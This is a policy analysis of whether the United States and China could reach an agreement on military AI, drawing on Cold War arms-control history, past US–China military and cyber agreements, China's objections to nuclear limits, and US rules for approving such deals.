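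Several of these agreements became possible once governments separated a narrow issue from a larger package. The hotline and the test ban both began as parts of plans for general disarmament. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. In 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, refused to agree a deal on intermediate-range missiles unless the United States accepted limits on its missile defence. He dropped the condition in February 1987, and the two sides signed a treaty that December. The equivalent for military AI would be to reach an agreement on nuclear launch decisions or encounters between drones without waiting for one on chips.

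### Three failures

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 was the first American proposal to control nuclear weapons. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

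The attempt to regulate submarines failed after states had signed the agreement. Under the law of naval war, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and ensure the crew's safety. A submarine that gave a warning lost its main advantage, stealth, and it had no room to take the crew aboard. In the First World War, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram surfaced submarines, which made giving a warning even more dangerous.

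Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines at a conference in Washington in 1921–22, but France and others objected. Governments instead reaffirmed existing limits on submarine warfare in treaties of 1930 and 1936. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow these limits on the day Britain entered the Second World War, then began to relax the order within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A forecaster in 1925 should have predicted that governments would sign rules on submarines, but the rules protected hardly anyone.

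American and Soviet officials held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. The Soviet Union had a working interceptor, while the United States had retired its own and was developing a better one. Soviet negotiators wanted to treat the American space shuttle as a potential weapon, and the two sides disagreed about whether to protect other countries' satellites. The talks stopped in June 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any chance of resuming them soon.

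The United States and the Soviet Union both showed that they could destroy satellites, then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without an agreement. This restraint arguably worked better than the Soviet Union's commitment under the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Why some weapons rules hold

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to regulate weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. By their ratings, 29 were at least partly successful. Six failed, three were short-lived, and three collapsed when there were no longer just two great military powers. It is unknown whether the three oldest succeeded.

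They explain these results by asking how much governments want a limit and whether it can work. The first depends on a weapon's military value compared with its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising a crisis. The second depends on four conditions:

- everyone understands what the rule forbids
- armed forces can obey it in practice
- each side can see whether the other is complying
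- few countries have to agree

In the Second World War, all the major powers had poison gas, but they hardly used it on the battlefield, and almost never against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" was a simple limit that enemies could observe without negotiating. Governments also kept the gas in central stores, where junior officers could not use it on their own initiative.

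Britain and Germany also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's cities. But their rules allowed attacks on military targets in or near cities, and bombers often missed. On 24 August 1940 German aircraft lost their way and bombed central London. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and both sides were soon bombing cities deliberately. Law made little difference compared with fear of retaliation. Treaties had banned gas before both world wars, but only the second ban held.

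The study has two weaknesses as a guide to the future. Its conditions come largely from the cases it uses to illustrate them, so their good fit with those cases is not an independent test. Its ratings are also generous in places. It rates the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", even though a superpower was among the violators.

### Applying the conditions to military AI

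AI's military value is the biggest obstacle to an agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones, whereas it describes AI as extremely valuable to both armies and companies. Scharre and Lamberth argue that hype can be as much of an obstacle as real value, because governments won't give up something they believe will win wars. But AI's value depends on how it is used, and is much higher for drones over the Taiwan Strait than for software that could launch nuclear weapons.

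Military AI is less obviously horrible than poison gas. Many people are repelled by the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill, but the victim of an autonomous drone suffers the same wounds as the victim of a piloted one. Swarms that sink warships far from any city are unlikely to provoke a public campaign. The stronger argument for limits is that AI could destabilise a crisis, a danger that worries generals more than voters. Opinion could change after a disaster, since governments did not fully understand the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them.

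Clear rules on military AI are possible only for specific uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a late nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology. A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch is almost as clear as a ban on gas, while a requirement for "appropriate human involvement" is vaguer and closer to the failed rules on bombing.

Drafters can also put exceptions in the definitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use of cluster munitions in all circumstances, but its definition excludes certain weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, which allowed Australia to keep an anti-tank shell. Negotiators could similarly ban autonomous weapons that target people and define the term to exclude missile defences. A US–Chinese agreement could also contain more complicated rules than a global one, as the bilateral agreements SALT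 I and New START did, but those applied to weapons in peacetime.

Whether armed forces could obey a rule depends on when it applies. A wartime rule requiring a person to approve every drone attack would resemble the rule for submarines, which lost their protection when they surfaced to follow it. A drone that has to wait for approval is useless when its communications are jammed. A commander might follow the rule for the first few days of a war and then drop it, as both sides did at sea. Nuclear weapons are more like gas held in central stores, because leaders keep the decision to use them to themselves. Accidents are also a problem for drones, since a swarm that misidentified a ferry could end mutual restraint as quickly as the lost bombers did in 1940.

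Because it is hard to see what a weapon's software does, Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments could instead limit physical features that are hard to change, such as size, range or payload. A government worried about swarms that hunt people could seek a ban on all small armed drones, however they are controlled. Cold War treaties used this method when they restricted whole classes of missile, including some without nuclear warheads. But the American and Chinese armies would have to give up remote-controlled drones too, and after the war in Ukraine neither is likely to agree. Scharre and Lamberth also suggest regulating behaviour that outsiders can observe, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement does.

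The United States and China could regulate encounters between their vessels without involving other countries, but a limit on cheap drones would soon raise the question of whether others should be bound too. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of missiles from North Korea and Iran, and one of Russia's complaints about the INF Treaty was that it did not bind China. Beijing could object in the same way if Japan or Taiwan built the drones that a bilateral deal denied to the PLA.

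New technology is also hard to regulate because drafters have to guess how it will develop. In 1899 governments banned gas delivered by projectiles, but in 1915 Germany released it from canisters instead. A rule that describes a particular kind of AI could fail in the same way. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend focusing on a weapon's purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development. If so, both the history of arms control and the two governments' incentives favour rules on nuclear launch and peacetime encounters.

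### Does a crisis have to come first?

The Cuban missile crisis helps explain why the hotline and the test ban followed within ten months. But the United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed each idea beforehand, so the crisis gave them a reason to finish work already under way. No comparable emergency preceded the Biological Weapons Convention or New START, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement grew out of years of smaller incidents.

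Crises have also stopped or delayed talks. The U-2 affair ended the first test ban negotiations, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed SALT by more than a year, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended the anti-satellite talks. In these cases one government blamed the other, whereas after the Cuban missile crisis both were afraid because they had nearly started a nuclear war. A collision between two drones with faulty software might therefore help a military AI agreement, while a Chinese cyberattack on an American port would probably set it back.

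A great shock may lead governments to propose agreements without reaching them. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* concludes from the 1940s that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis can turn radical ideas into official policy. The Baruch Plan became official US policy less than a year after Hiroshima, but it failed.

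### Does a deal need rough parity?

Parity seems to matter mainly when an agreement limits numbers. By the time of SALT I, the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind the United States. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set an unequal ratio, allowing Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. It helped limit naval building for 14 years, but Japan resented the ratio and let the system expire.

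Countries have reached other kinds of agreement despite large imbalances. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet they agreed on a hotline and a test ban. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States, because both sides had to eliminate all the missiles it covered. The failure of the Baruch Plan is the best evidence that agreement requires parity, since the plan asked the Soviet Union not to build a weapon that the United States already had and would keep for the time being.

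China now makes the parity argument itself. It has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China's disarmament ambassador said in February that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first, according to Liang.

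Military AI has no equivalent of a warhead count, so the two governments could argue indefinitely about who is ahead. Such a dispute would be a serious problem for a cap on drones or computing power, but it would hardly matter for a promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans.

### Do modest agreements lead to larger ones?

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow. The test ban treaty came six weeks later, and U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) describes it as a precursor to the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. SALT I led to further talks and eventually to the deep cuts of the 1990s. Scharre and Lamberth think each success raised the odds of the next.

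The test ban also shows how a modest deal can make a larger one harder to reach. Kimball and Boese explain that moving tests underground removed the most visible and hated part of the arms race, which reduced public pressure for a complete ban. Kennedy had also won the military's support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Testing continued for three more decades. Governments finished negotiating a comprehensive ban only in 1996, and it has never entered into force.

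Other modest steps did not grow into larger ones. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted for more than fifty years without leading to limits on either navy. The five original nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have held a formal dialogue since 2010, but the Arms Control Association finds that it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

Early steps that led to further agreements usually gave both sides a specific next task. SALT I, for instance, froze missile launchers for only five years and committed both governments to keep negotiating. The US–China incident channel would be more useful as a first step if its text required experts to meet by a set date and define what counts as a military incident. Without such a task, leaders could cite the channel as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

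It is also hard to tell whether one agreement causes the next. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and better relations could have produced both the hotline and the test ban. If so, a minor US–China agreement would suggest that a larger one had become more likely, but would not help bring it about.

### Why signed treaties are a biased sample

The table includes only agreements that were signed, seven in all. To estimate the chance that talks succeed, we would also need the talks that failed, which are harder to find. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in Europe for more than 15 years without a result. Scharre and Lamberth mention those talks, but their list of 44 attempts omits them and the failed Baruch Plan, while including the later treaty on conventional forces. The high success rate in their list therefore describes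 how rules fare once they exist, not how likely two governments are to agree on them.

The same bias can make a condition look more important than it is. Suppose that history contained 40 sets of talks, divided as follows:

| | Agreement | No agreement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | 6 | 15 | 29% |
| Without a crisis | 4 | 15 | 21% |

Nobody has a complete list of failed arms control talks, so this example uses invented numbers. A crisis raises the chance of success only from 21 to 29 percent, because 60 percent of the ten agreements followed a crisis, but so did half of the failures. Someone who studied only the agreements might conclude that crises are very important.

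Leaving out failed talks also lowers estimates of how long an agreement takes. The median time from proposal to signature in the seven cases is about four years. Adding the Baruch Plan and the anti-satellite talks, neither of which produced a signed agreement, raises it to about five. Adding more failures would raise it further, and if more than half of all talks failed, there would be no median time.

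The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because they agree to terms that require little more than they would have done anyway. A good record of compliance with such treaties is therefore poor evidence that more demanding ones would work. Dodge and Hochberg rely on a harsher version of this argument from the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms limits between adversaries are politically impossible. The INF Treaty, which eliminated more than 2,600 missiles, is hard to reconcile with that view, although Gray's supporters could reply that Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet aims.

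One way to reduce the bias is to start from dangerous technologies instead of treaties, as Vaynman and Volpe did with their 24 cases. The first bilateral agreement to address the dangers of nuclear weapons, the hotline, came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, which implies a rate of about 6 percent a year. But nuclear weapons come to mind partly because they led to so many agreements. Anti-satellite weapons have existed for more than 60 years without a treaty between Washington and Moscow to limit them. Counting both technologies gives one first agreement in roughly 80 years, or a little over 1 percent a year. The expert forecasts imply an annual rate of 3 or 4 percent, which is between these two figures, and two technologies are too few to show that the forecasts are wrong.

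## Earlier military and cyber agreements between the two countries

China took no part in most of the Cold War agreements, so its dealings with the United States are better evidence of how it would treat a deal on military AI. Since 1998 the two militaries have signed several agreements on meetings, phone calls and safe encounters. In 2015 the two presidents also promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but none of these agreements limits weapons.

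### 1998: an agreement to meet

In 1994 an American carrier group tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and China sent fighters towards the American aircraft. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to set up talks on such encounters, and their defence ministers signed an agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* provides for a yearly meeting led by an admiral or general, working groups of specialists, and special meetings on particular concerns. It took effect on signature, and either side can end it with three months' notice.

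The agreement contains no rules for ships or aircraft. It only suggests topics for discussion, such as how ships should communicate when they meet.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after their emergency landing. At a special meeting of the two militaries that September, the Americans wanted to make such surveillance flights safer, but the Chinese wanted them to stop. The two sides could not agree on whether the flights were lawful.

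The supposedly annual meetings were also irregular. The April 2002 meeting was only the third, according to the U.S. State Department (2002). Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, calls the arrangement "essentially moribund" until Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012. It has since recovered. The two sides met in Hawaii in November 2025, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). They met in Shanghai a year later and settled the agenda for a 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

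### 2014: rules for encounters and notices of activity

China long opposed rules for military encounters because they implied that the two countries were adversaries like the Cold War superpowers, according to a press summary from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. President Xi Jinping changed this position in June 2013, when he suggested confidence-building measures to President Barack Obama.

A near miss in August 2014 gave the talks urgency. A Chinese fighter came within 30 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft and rolled to show its weapons. Eight weeks of negotiations followed, including five week-long meetings, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon* on Andrew Erickson's website. The two defence ministries signed two memoranda on 10 November, less than three months after the incident. The comparable US–Soviet agreement on naval incidents took four years.

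The negotiators didn't have to invent many rules, which probably helped. The preamble of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) refers to collision regulations that already bound both countries and to a naval code that both navies had helped to write, so accepting these rules was not a concession to the other side. Zhou, writing from a Chinese military academy, argued in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015) that the memorandum somehow put the two militaries on an equal footing, although China's was much weaker.

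The first version covered ships. The two sides added rules for aircraft in September 2015, through the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015). Under these rules, a pilot who intercepts another aircraft should keep a safe distance, and the pilot of the intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Both should identify themselves, speak English and avoid rude gestures.

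The text doesn't define a safe distance. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) also points out that pilots are asked to follow the rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Either side could therefore ignore a rule without clearly breaking it. Glaser expected Americans to do this too, since a US bomber crossing China's air defence zone to assert a right of passage would be unlikely to answer a Chinese interceptor.

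Behaviour has varied widely under the same rules. Glaser reports that unsafe intercepts became less frequent in the year after the signing, although a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance plane on 15 September 2015, the day the first of the two countries signed the air rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) cites at least nine unsafe air incidents over the South China Sea between March and May 2020. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, and then reported a sharp fall after Biden and Xi met that November.

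These figures come from one side, which also decides what counts as risky. But they swung widely while the memorandum's text stayed the same, which suggests that Chinese pilots respond more to the state of relations between the two countries, or to orders that reflect it, than to the memorandum.

Under the other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), each side may brief the other on new policy documents and invite it to watch exercises. All of this is voluntary, and despite the memorandum's title, its original text doesn't require advance notice of an exercise or a missile launch. Neither side may reveal the content of a notification without the other's written permission, so outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works. Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *In Confidence* raised this problem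 soon after the signing.

Washington also wanted the two countries to warn each other of ballistic missile launches, but no annex covering this has appeared. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), and it gave Washington some notice before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. China therefore seems to object less to giving notice than to being obliged to give it to the United States.

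### Did Chinese cyber theft fall after 2015?

Presidents Obama and Xi announced in September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not sign a joint text, and the commitment did not cover spying on governments. The two sides also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime.

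China made the commitment after pressure from the United States. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking companies. A year later, officials blamed Beijing for the theft of millions of personnel files from the US government, and the White House was reportedly considering retaliation, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The commitment still surprised many specialists because Beijing had never formally acknowledged conducting cyber operations, as The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* explains.

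The best-known evidence on compliance is a June 2016 study by FireEye, an American security company. Over almost three and a half years, FireEye followed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, according to SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. It identified 182 successful breaches of American targets by these groups and found that such breaches had become much rarer. A Lawfare article uses the study to argue that theft of American intellectual property fell rapidly to "near-zero levels" after the promise.

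FireEye was more cautious about the cause. Its summary, which Strategic Study India (2016) reprinted, dates the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It links the change to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and US government action. FedScoop reports that the agreement may have sped up an existing trend.

An existing trend makes the effect of the promise hard to measure. Suppose hackers broke into 60 companies one year and 20 the next, and the governments then made the promise. If the number fell to 7 the following year, the promise might have had no effect, because breaches were already falling by two-thirds a year and would have reached about 7 if that trend had continued.

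Some of the decline may also reflect better concealment or different targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that John Carlin, a senior Justice Department official, said the attacks had become fewer but more focused. It also cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. According to reporting by David Sanger, summarised by China Digital Times (2016), American intelligence officials saw some evidence that the hacking had moved from the PLA to intelligence agencies, which could describe it as national security spying.

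According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, Carlin credited American policy, comparing indictments, sanctions and the agreement to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign". Former officials and other experts quoted in the article were less sure the US government deserved so much credit.

Hacking did not stop completely. FireEye found that 13 Chinese groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. At least one group appeared to have breached chip manufacturers for their intellectual property, which would violate the promise if the Chinese government supported it. In two other American companies, the hackers left hidden access, but FireEye found no evidence of stolen data. According to Carrier Management (2016), both companies had government contracts, so the hackers may have been after military secrets, which the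 promise allowed. A senior American official told Fortune (2016) that the US government was not ready to say China was fully complying.

China's later record of compliance is worse. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month, prosecutors charged two men they accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets. China denied the accusations. In May 2026 CNAS described Beijing's compliance with the agreement as poor.

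The promise probably contributed to a real but temporary fall in commercial hacking, which is more than many sceptics expected from an unsigned text. However, the threat of sanctions may have caused most of the fall. A promise about military AI would also be harder to monitor. Companies could hire FireEye to examine their own networks, but nobody outside the PLA can examine the software on its drones.

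### How military contact stops and restarts

Washington cut military contact in protest after the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989, and since then Beijing has done so more often than Washington has.

| Start | Reason | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Tiananmen Square crackdown | Most military ties, by American decision | Some ties resumed in 1993 |
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Most military ties | Talks resumed in 2000 |
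| 2010 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Most high-level visits and talks | The US defence secretary visited Beijing in January 2011 |
| 2018 | Arms sale to Taiwan, and sanctions on a PLA department that bought Russian weapons | Some visits and talks | Contact continued at a lower level |
| August 2022 | US House speaker's visit to Taiwan | Talks between regional commanders, yearly policy talks and maritime meetings | Talks resumed after the Woodside summit of November 2023 |
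| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Talks on nuclear arms control | No public second round |

Restoring contact after a suspension can take more than a year, as it did after August 2022. The presidents agreed to resume contact at Woodside in November 2023. The two countries' top officers spoke by video that December, and policy talks resumed in January 2024. According to the Institute of Regional Studies, a Pakistani research centre, the maritime meetings did not restart until April 2024, after a break that began in December 2021.

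Xi's dismissal of Defence Minister Li Shangfu in October 2023 may have helped. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and after he became minister in March 2023, China refused a formal meeting between him and his American counterpart while the sanctions remained in place.

The suspension was in force when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said the American response had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

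The two militaries already had rules for such a call. They had signed an agreement on a secure telephone link in 2008 and added procedures in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal naming the callers, the reason and a time. The other side should reply within 24 hours, "positively or negatively in writing". These procedures are voluntary and explicitly allow a refusal, so China could decline Austin's call without breaking them.

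Twenty-four hours would also be far too long to wait after a collision between armed drones. An AI incident channel with the same terms could fail in the same way, even if both governments followed them.

Washington generally considers military contact most necessary when relations are bad, while Beijing often treats it as a result of good relations or a way to put pressure on Washington. In a collection from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Su Liuqiang, a researcher in Shanghai, observes that high-level contact "grinds to a halt" without presidential diplomacy. Amanda Hsiao, an analyst at Eurasia Group, warns in the same collection that a thaw led by two presidents can end just as quickly "at a leader's whim".

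Working-level talks may now be somewhat more durable. In November 2024 China refused a defence ministers' meeting because of arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime session still went ahead, as Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *U.S.-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* notes. The crisis communications group held its fourth meeting in November 2026, and Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) mentions reports that the US defence secretary might soon visit China. But these contacts have not yet faced a crisis as serious as the one in August 2022.

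### Why China refuses nuclear limits

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on nuclear arms control, in November 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China was also reluctant because it has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. It also thinks openness would help the stronger side more, because American officers would learn about weaknesses that a smaller force needs to hide.

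The second argument makes military sense, because openness could eliminate a weaker country's deterrent but not a stronger one's. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and another has 100, and inspections would let an enemy find and destroy 95 percent of either force. The larger country would have 50 missiles left and the smaller one 5. If the enemy's defences could shoot down 20, the larger country could still retaliate with 30, but the smaller one would have none.

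Chinese officials extend this reasoning to conventional forces. They have resisted agreements on rules of engagement as well as arms control because such agreements could restrict their options or weaken their strategic position, according to the Congressional Research Service.

China's argument for secrecy in nuclear arms control also applies to inspections of military AI, and its argument against unequal limits applies to a freeze on capabilities. Its demand that the stronger side cut first is harder to apply, because AI has no equivalent of a warhead count to show which side is stronger. If an agreement counted small drones, China might have more to cut than the United States.

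These objections are weak arguments against a shared rule requiring human decisions. China accepted the Lima pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions only four months after suspending the arms control talks.

China's position could also change as its forces grow. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so secrecy would matter less. But Beijing may keep using an argument that has worked well for decades, even if the original reason for it has weakened.

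### Six signatures since 1998

The two militaries have signed at least four separate agreements since the beginning of 1998, and two substantial additions to them.

| Year | Signed text | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Maritime consultation agreement | Yearly meetings |
| 2008 | Defence telephone link agreement | Secure calls |
| 2014 | Memorandum on major military activities | Briefings and observers at exercises |
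| 2014 | Memorandum on air and maritime encounters | Safe behaviour |
| 2015 | Annex on crisis calls | Procedure for using the telephone link |
| 2015 | Supplement on air encounters | Safe behaviour between aircraft |

A broader count would include a 2008 arrangement to search Chinese archives for records of missing American servicemen, and agreements to hold talks between the two armies (2015) and the two joint staffs (2017). The 2015 cyber promise does not belong in either count because it was neither signed nor mainly military.

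The two countries signed the six texts in four of the 29 years from 1998 to 2026, or about 14 percent of years. If that rate continued, the chance of another signed military text from 2027 through 2030 would be 1 − 0.86⁴, or about 45 percent. Most such texts might have nothing to do with AI. If AI were a subject in a quarter of the years with a signature, the chance of an agreement on military AI would be about 13 percent. The experts' 16 percent forecast, adjusted for a year without an agreement, is about the same, but the match depends entirely on the guess of a quarter. A tenth would give 5 percent, and a half would give 25 percent.

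The agreements are also too clustered in time for a constant rate of signing to be reliable. Four of the six came within eleven months in 2014 and 2015, when both presidents wanted results and a near miss had alarmed their officials. The two militaries have signed no more since, although they now plan a memorandum on crisis communications.

None of the six agreements limits weapons, but that does not prove that the next one won't. Even if one in five military agreements included such a limit, there would be about a 26 percent chance that six in a row had none. China's stated reluctance to accept limits while it is behind is stronger evidence that the next agreement won't include them.

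The easiest way to add AI to this list may be through an existing agreement. Both 2014 memoranda allow new annexes if the two sides agree, and the air rules took only ten months to add. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, writes for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy that rules on uncrewed craft are increasingly needed because incidents involving them have become more frequent in the western Pacific. An annex on autonomous craft would count as a signed agreement on military AI, though the memorandum's exception for "mission requirements" could weaken it too.

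## Approval at home and survival after signature

The six military texts that the United States and China have signed since 1998 took effect without a vote in the US Senate. A new memorandum could do the same, such as one in which the two presidents promise, without legal force, that a human will decide on any use of nuclear weapons and approve any major military action. A legally binding limit on weapons, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would need approval from lawmakers in both countries.

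### What a president can sign alone

A US president does not need Congress's permission to sign the memorandum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department relied solely on the president's constitutional power to represent the country abroad as the authority for every non-binding text it reported publicly up to July 2026. Those texts include a memorandum signed with Iran in June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

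Congress would normally learn of the memorandum after it was signed. The Case–Zablocki Act, which Congress extended to non-binding texts in 2022, requires the secretary of state to send each month's new agreements to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. The requirement covers a non-binding text if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing.

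The government would almost certainly have to report a promise between the two presidents. But the act exempts non-binding texts that rest on the Pentagon's own authority, so if the two defence ministers signed the same words, the government might not have to report them. The planned memorandum on crisis communication could fall under this exemption.

Even a text that Congress receives may not be published. The State Department has to publish most agreements within about four months, but the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* exempts those on military operations or exercises. This exemption could cover a promise to give notice of drone swarm exercises.

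American officials must put binding oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit rule for non-binding ones. If Trump and Xi agreed only orally in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions, American law may not require any record of the agreement.

The State Department also reports late. In June 2026 Congress's audit office told it to make its reports more timely and complete, and in August a federal judge allowed a lawsuit over late and missing publications to proceed. If a government web page lists no agreement a month after a summit, that is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was signed.

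### When Congress has to approve

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved New START with 71 votes in 2010. A treaty with China would face a Congress in which both parties support expanding the military and technological rivalry with Beijing, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026).

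A president could try to avoid the Senate by making the ban an executive agreement. The State Department has relied on the president's constitutional powers alone for some binding agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine. But a law dating from 1961 makes this harder for arms control. It forbids any action under an act of Congress that would obligate the United States to limit its armed forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or new legislation.

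The law would not cover the leaders' memorandum, because the memorandum creates no legal obligation, but it might cover the ban. Until 1994 the law covered any limit on American forces. Congress then added the words "militarily significant", which the section does not define. A ban on a kind of drone that the army had never bought might not be militarily significant, but a ban on the swarms meant for the Taiwan Strait would be. A binding rule on who approves an attack is harder to classify, because it restricts how forces use weapons without removing any.

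The law's wording restricts actions taken under an "Act", so a president who relied only on the Constitution could argue that it did not apply. Many members of Congress would object, but they might struggle to get a ruling, because courts have often found that plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge a president's foreign policy decisions.

An ordinary act of Congress would be enough to approve an agreement. It needs a majority in each house, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. A treaty needs 67 votes in a full Senate but does not need the House's approval. Congress approved SALT I by ordinary act in 1972. The Justice Department has since concluded that Congress can also authorise a president to change the country's obligations under an existing arms control treaty.

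The annual defence bill would be the obvious vehicle, because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through it, according to Lawfare. Opponents could use the same bill to block funding for carrying out a deal, even a memorandum on which they had no vote. Spending laws set a precedent in civilian science by barring NASA from most direct cooperation with China since 2011.

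Supporters could also use the bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang. It would also require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. If these clauses became law, the Pentagon would have to follow the nuclear half of the leaders' memorandum whatever China did, and it would already be collecting the data that an incident channel needs.

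### What American officers may show the PLA

The United States sold weapons to China in the 1980s, when the two countries cooperated against the Soviet Union (Kan 2010, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). The Tiananmen crackdown ended that closeness in 1989, and in 1999 Congress limited what military contacts with the PLA could include.

The law is still in force, and its current text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Exchange of Defense Personnel Between United States and Friendly Foreign Countries*. The defence secretary may not authorise a contact with the PLA that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance, classified information, access to defence laboratories and "other advanced capabilities". Search-and-rescue and humanitarian work is exempt.

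The law allows American officers to talk about these subjects unless the secretary judges that the exposure is inappropriate and creates a risk. A cautious secretary could therefore refuse almost anything, while a willing one could allow a good deal. The law restricts contacts by the armed forces, so it would not hinder diplomats negotiating the leaders' memorandum.

Verifying compliance with the ban would be much harder. Chinese officers who watched an American drone test, or inspected the circuit that fires the drone's gun, would see an advanced capability. An act of Congress approving the ban could include an exception for inspections. Without one, Pentagon lawyers would have to clear each visit.

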